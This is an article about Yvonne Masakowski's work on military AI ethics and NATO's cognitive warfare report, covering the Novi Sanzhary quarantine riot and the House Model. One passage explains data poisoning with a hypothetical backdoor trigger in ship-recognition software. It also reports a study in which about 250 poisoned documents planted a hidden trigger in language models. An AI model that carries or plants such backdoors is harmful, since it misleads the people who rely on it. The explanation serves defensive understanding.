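Shook, Solymosi and Giordano distinguish "soft" AI, which people program and control, from "hard" AI, which develops characteristics that its builders did not directly give it. With soft AI, an investigator can trace a bad result back to a builder or operator. Courts would probably try to do the same with hard AI, but they could fail if the system had changed in ways that nobody designed. This is a difficulty for Shanks Kaurin and Hart, because a court can be unsure which person to blame even when the machine is only an instrument. Masakowski asks in the preface whether AI should have ethical rules that act as its conscience, and she lets her contributors disagree about it.

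### Reception

The book seems to have attracted little attention outside military education. Thomas Culora reviewed it in the *Naval War College Review* (volume 74, number 2, 2021), but the Naval War College, where Masakowski had taught and several of her contributors worked, publishes that journal. The price probably didn't help, since the publisher charges £77.99 each for the hardback and electronic editions.

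A similar collection, *AI at War* (2021), had better-known contributors. Tangredi, a professor at the War College, edited it with Galdorisi. According to a favourable review from NDU Press (2022), the publishing arm of the Pentagon's National Defense University, a former commander of US forces in Europe wrote the foreword and a former head of the National Security Agency wrote the epilogue. Some of the book's 19 chapters cover particular naval tasks, such as command and intelligence, so a serving officer would probably find it more practical than Masakowski's. Her book has more to offer a reader who wants to know who is responsible when an AI system gets something wrong.

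## NATO work on cognitive warfare and her latest known role

Masakowski predicted in 2020 that the next world war would centre on the control of information. She then co-chaired HFM-ET-356, a one-year NATO team studying that kind of conflict, with Janet Blatny of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They edited the team's report, *Mitigating and Responding to Cognitive Warfare* (Masakowski and Blatny, 2023), which came out in March 2023, six months after the report on leader development.

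"ET" stands for exploratory team, which NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) uses to survey a subject before member countries commit to longer research. The 151-page report is mostly about what NATO should study, not whether particular defences work. Blatny's earlier research was in a very different field and included the detection of airborne bacteria.

### What the team meant by cognitive warfare

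The team described cognitive warfare as exploiting human cognition (perception, attention, memory and reasoning) to disrupt, undermine, influence or change people's decisions. This resembles psychological operations, which NATO doctrine describes as planned activities that use communication and other means to influence the perceptions, attitudes and behaviour of approved audiences. A leaflet that tells enemy soldiers how to surrender safely is a typical example. The team thought cognitive warfare went further, because it tries to change how people think as well as what they think, and can target a whole society in peacetime.

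James Giordano, who co-wrote a chapter of Masakowski's 2020 book, makes the same distinction. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, Giordano (2026) says he worked on NATO's first studies of cognitive warfare from 2018, and that these already stressed that it was not merely "PSYOPS with better tools".

The distinction is hard to apply. An adversary might flood a country with contradictory stories about an explosion. If people believe that a certain party planted the bomb, this is ordinary propaganda. If they decide that nobody can ever know what happened, and stop following the news, the campaign has changed how they treat evidence in general. The second effect may deserve a separate term, but propagandists were producing it long before social media, and an outside observer often can't tell which effect they intended.

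According to the report, cognitive warfare has no agreed definition, and this had not changed much by late 2025. *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) traces the idea to China's People's Liberation Army more than a decade ago and finds that there is still no common understanding of it. Writers also disagree about whether a "cognitive domain" exists. In military usage, a domain is an area of operations such as land, sea or cyberspace, and recognising a new one tends to bring new commands and budgets.

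*Defining Cognitive Warfare*, a literature review, sorts existing definitions into a minimalist and a maximalist school. It compares them on how they distinguish cognitive warfare from neighbouring fields, who wages it and against whom, how much it depends on cyberspace, whether it is lawful, and the role of intent.

Whether something counts as a cognitive attack can depend on intent alone. An article in The Three Swords (2025), the magazine of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes cognitive attacks as orchestrated information activities "designed with hostile intent". If a foreign agency invents a rumour and a frightened shopkeeper posts it because she believes it, this description covers the agency but not the shopkeeper, even if her post does more of the damage. That seems right for deciding whom to blame, but it is less helpful to an official who has to stop the rumour without yet knowing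 where it came from.

### The riot in Novi Sanzhary

One case in the report took place in Novi Sanzhary, a small town in central Ukraine. In February 2020 the Ukrainian government flew about 70 people home from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the COVID-19 outbreak began, and sent them to a sanatorium in the town for two weeks of quarantine. Residents blocked the road, burned tyres and threw stones at the buses. Nine police officers were injured. The health minister joined the evacuees in quarantine to calm people, and none of the evacuees turned out to have the virus.

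On the day the buses arrived, Ukraine had no confirmed cases, but an email that appeared to come from the health ministry claimed it had five. Ukraine's security service said the email had come from abroad.

The case is a good illustration because the deception took little effort. People were already afraid of the virus and many distrusted the government, so a short false message from an apparently official source could increase both fear and distrust. Whoever wrote the email did not need to persuade anyone of an ideology or invent a new fear.

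It is weaker as evidence of the email's effect. Officials had said little in advance about where the evacuees would go, and people in other Ukrainian towns also protested when they heard they might have to host evacuees. There might well have been a riot in Novi Sanzhary without the email. To estimate its effect, investigators would have to know how many of the people at the roadblock had seen it before deciding to go there.

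The case also shows how uncertain the team's distinction is. The email changed what some people believed about the number of infections, but it is much less clear whether it changed how they think. A traditional psychological operation could have used the same trick.

### The House Model

The team organised the research it wanted in a diagram of a house, with three pillars representing the sciences that NATO would need. Cognitive neuroscience studies how the brain produces attention, emotion and judgement. Cognitive and behavioural science studies how people reason and act, including the errors they make under pressure. Social and cultural science studies groups, including why people in a town might trust a neighbour's post over a minister's statement.

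The four bars across the pillars are practical problems that all three sciences could help solve. Applied to Novi Sanzhary, they would cover roughly the following.

| Bar | What it is about | In Novi Sanzhary |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness and sensemaking | Noticing an attack and working out what it means | Connecting a fake email, local rumours and a roadblock while there is still time to respond |
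| Cognitive effects | What the attack does to people's thinking | More fear of infection, less trust in the ministry |
| Modus operandi | How the attacker operates | Imitating an official source on the day the buses arrived |
| Technology and force multipliers | Tools that increase the attack's reach or power | Email and social media |

The first bar is close to Masakowski's old subject. The sonar operators she studied had to infer a ship's position from ambiguous sounds, and an official watching social media has to infer a campaign from ambiguous posts. The second task is probably harder, because a crew can eventually check the ship's position, while an official may never learn whether a foreign agency ran a hundred angry accounts or each belonged to a different person.

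The team also related the model to the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An attacker can interfere at each stage. He can hide or fake what people observe, exploit their fears and loyalties so that they misinterpret a true observation, rush their decisions, or discourage them from acting.

The loop works a little differently here than in a battle, where the faster side has the advantage. In Novi Sanzhary, the residents went through it so quickly that they acted on a false picture before anyone had corrected it. The authorities needed to be faster, but the residents would have done better to wait a day. So a defence against cognitive warfare has to speed up one group's decisions and slow down another's, and advice to commanders about deciding faster covers only the first task.

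The model is sensible as a plan for research. NATO could use it to see, for instance, that it was paying for many tools to detect false posts but for little work on why people believe them. But the model does not rank the problems or include a way to measure whether an attack succeeded. Nearly any influence campaign would fit somewhere in the house, so an analyst learns very little from finding that one fits.

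### AI, poisoned data and cognitive security

Masakowski wrote the first chapter with Blatny and the seventh with Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen, a specialist in influence operations at the Norwegian institute. In the seventh, she and Sivertsen argue that AI widens the reach of disinformation, that an adversary can mislead people by corrupting the data their AI systems learn from, and that NATO needs "cognitive security".

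The claim about reach has held up well. In 2020, a foreign propagandist targeting one Ukrainian town needed someone who could write convincing Ukrainian. A language model can now write a thousand different messages in the local style and answer replies. In *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, van Diggelen, Rowa and colleagues (2025) expect AI to intensify foreign information operations so much that they may overwhelm human defenders.

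But a campaign can reach people without changing their minds. Eady and colleagues, in a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, studied Americans whom Russian accounts had reached on Twitter before the 2016 presidential election. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and most of those who saw a lot of the material were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covered one campaign on one platform, before modern AI, so it doesn't prove that all such campaigns fail. It does mean that the number of fake accounts or views is a poor measure of the damage.

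NATO's researchers heard similar doubts at the STO's symposium on cognitive warfare in Madrid in November 2023, where one paper examined mismatches between NATO's concept and academic research. The objection is serious for the House Model because its pillars rely on those same academic fields. If psychologists find that beliefs are usually hard to change from outside, NATO should worry less about mass persuasion and more about cases such as Novi Sanzhary, where a false message gives frightened people a reason to act at once.

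Masakowski's warning about corrupted data is more original and follows more directly from her earlier research. Engineers call this technique data poisoning. For example, a navy might train software to recognise ships from photographs, and an adversary might secretly add pictures of its own warships, each with a small white stripe on the hull and the label "fishing vessel". The software learns that the stripe means a fishing boat. It does well in trials, where no ship has the stripe, so the navy's officers come to trust it. In a crisis, the adversary paints the stripe on its real warships, and the software identifies them as fishing vessels.

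Here the attacker influences the officer's thinking through a machine she has good reason to trust. She never sees any propaganda, so a course on recognising disinformation would not help her. Access to the original picture would help, because she could compare the label with it. Sonar experts wanted the same access to raw data. Testing the software on data the supplier had never handled would also help.

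A later experiment suggests that poisoning is easier than one might expect, which supports Masakowski's view that a small amount of bad data can be dangerous. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Learning from far more text did not protect the larger models. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could plant a subtle bias in a military system as easily.

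Cognitive security is the least precise of her ideas. Broadly, it means protecting people's ability to perceive, reason and decide against hostile manipulation. A headquarters could check its data, run exercises with false reports, and require a second officer to confirm surprising information through another channel. These modest measures are probably worth the effort.

Protecting the thinking of a whole population is much more difficult, because the government has to decide which influences are hostile. The residents of Novi Sanzhary believed a false report, but some of their anger was about a real failure to consult them. An official could easily have dismissed all of it as foreign manipulation. A programme to detect attacks on public opinion would also involve a good deal of government monitoring of citizens, which Masakowski had worried about in 2020.

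### Defence and attack

The team's mandate was solely defensive, but Chapter 6 of its report, which Masakowski did not write, also mentions offensive use. A defensive mandate limits what the team may recommend, but readers can still use the findings offensively. Research on which messages make a crowd panic, for example, can help someone calm the crowd or cause the panic.

Reuters reported in June 2024 that the US military had secretly used fake social media accounts posing as Filipinos to turn people in the Philippines against China's COVID-19 vaccine. The campaign began in 2020, the year of the Novi Sanzhary riot, and it too exploited fear of the disease and distrust of the authorities. It seems to fit the team's description of cognitive warfare. The operation was American, not NATO's, but it makes it harder to treat cognitive warfare as something only the alliance's adversaries do.

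A report about defence could have addressed this by listing the methods NATO members should refuse to use themselves. The list might include impersonating doctors or health ministries, because people who learn of the deception may later distrust real medical advice.

### Later NATO work and her latest documented role

NATO has since given the subject more prominence. The STO released the *NATO Chief Scientist Research Report on Cognitive Warfare* in December 2025. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare* (2026), the report treats cognitive warfare as a strategic research challenge and examines how it shapes human behaviour through technology and other means. It also presents the STO's research as a way to improve NATO's operational readiness, a more practical aim than that of the survey Masakowski and Blatny led.

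Giordano welcomed the report as a timely recognition that conflict is increasingly about how people perceive, interpret, decide and act. He is well informed but not neutral, since he says NATO's efforts echo his own group's work.

Other researchers have started work on countermeasures. Van Diggelen and colleagues, who work at Dutch and Australian defence research institutes, argue that defenders will need AI to match the scale and tempo of the attacks. As in missile defence, people may have too little time to check what the AI proposes. A mistake could do serious harm, for instance if the system labelled a real protest as a foreign campaign.

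Basic questions also remain open. In April 2026 NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn published *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare* (Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor, 2026). An ontology sets out what kinds of things a field deals with and how they relate. Researchers would normally want one before they built tools, but this work was still going on three years after the House Model.

Masakowski's latest documented role dates from March 2023. The report on cognitive warfare lists her under the US Naval War College, which probably refers to her research fellowship there. Her contact address is at a NATO innovation hub, which could mean that she had a job there, but NATO might equally have given her the address so that she could work with the rest of the team. A search for more recent work may need to include other spellings of her name, because the US government's catalogue of technical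 reports lists her as "Masakowsi".
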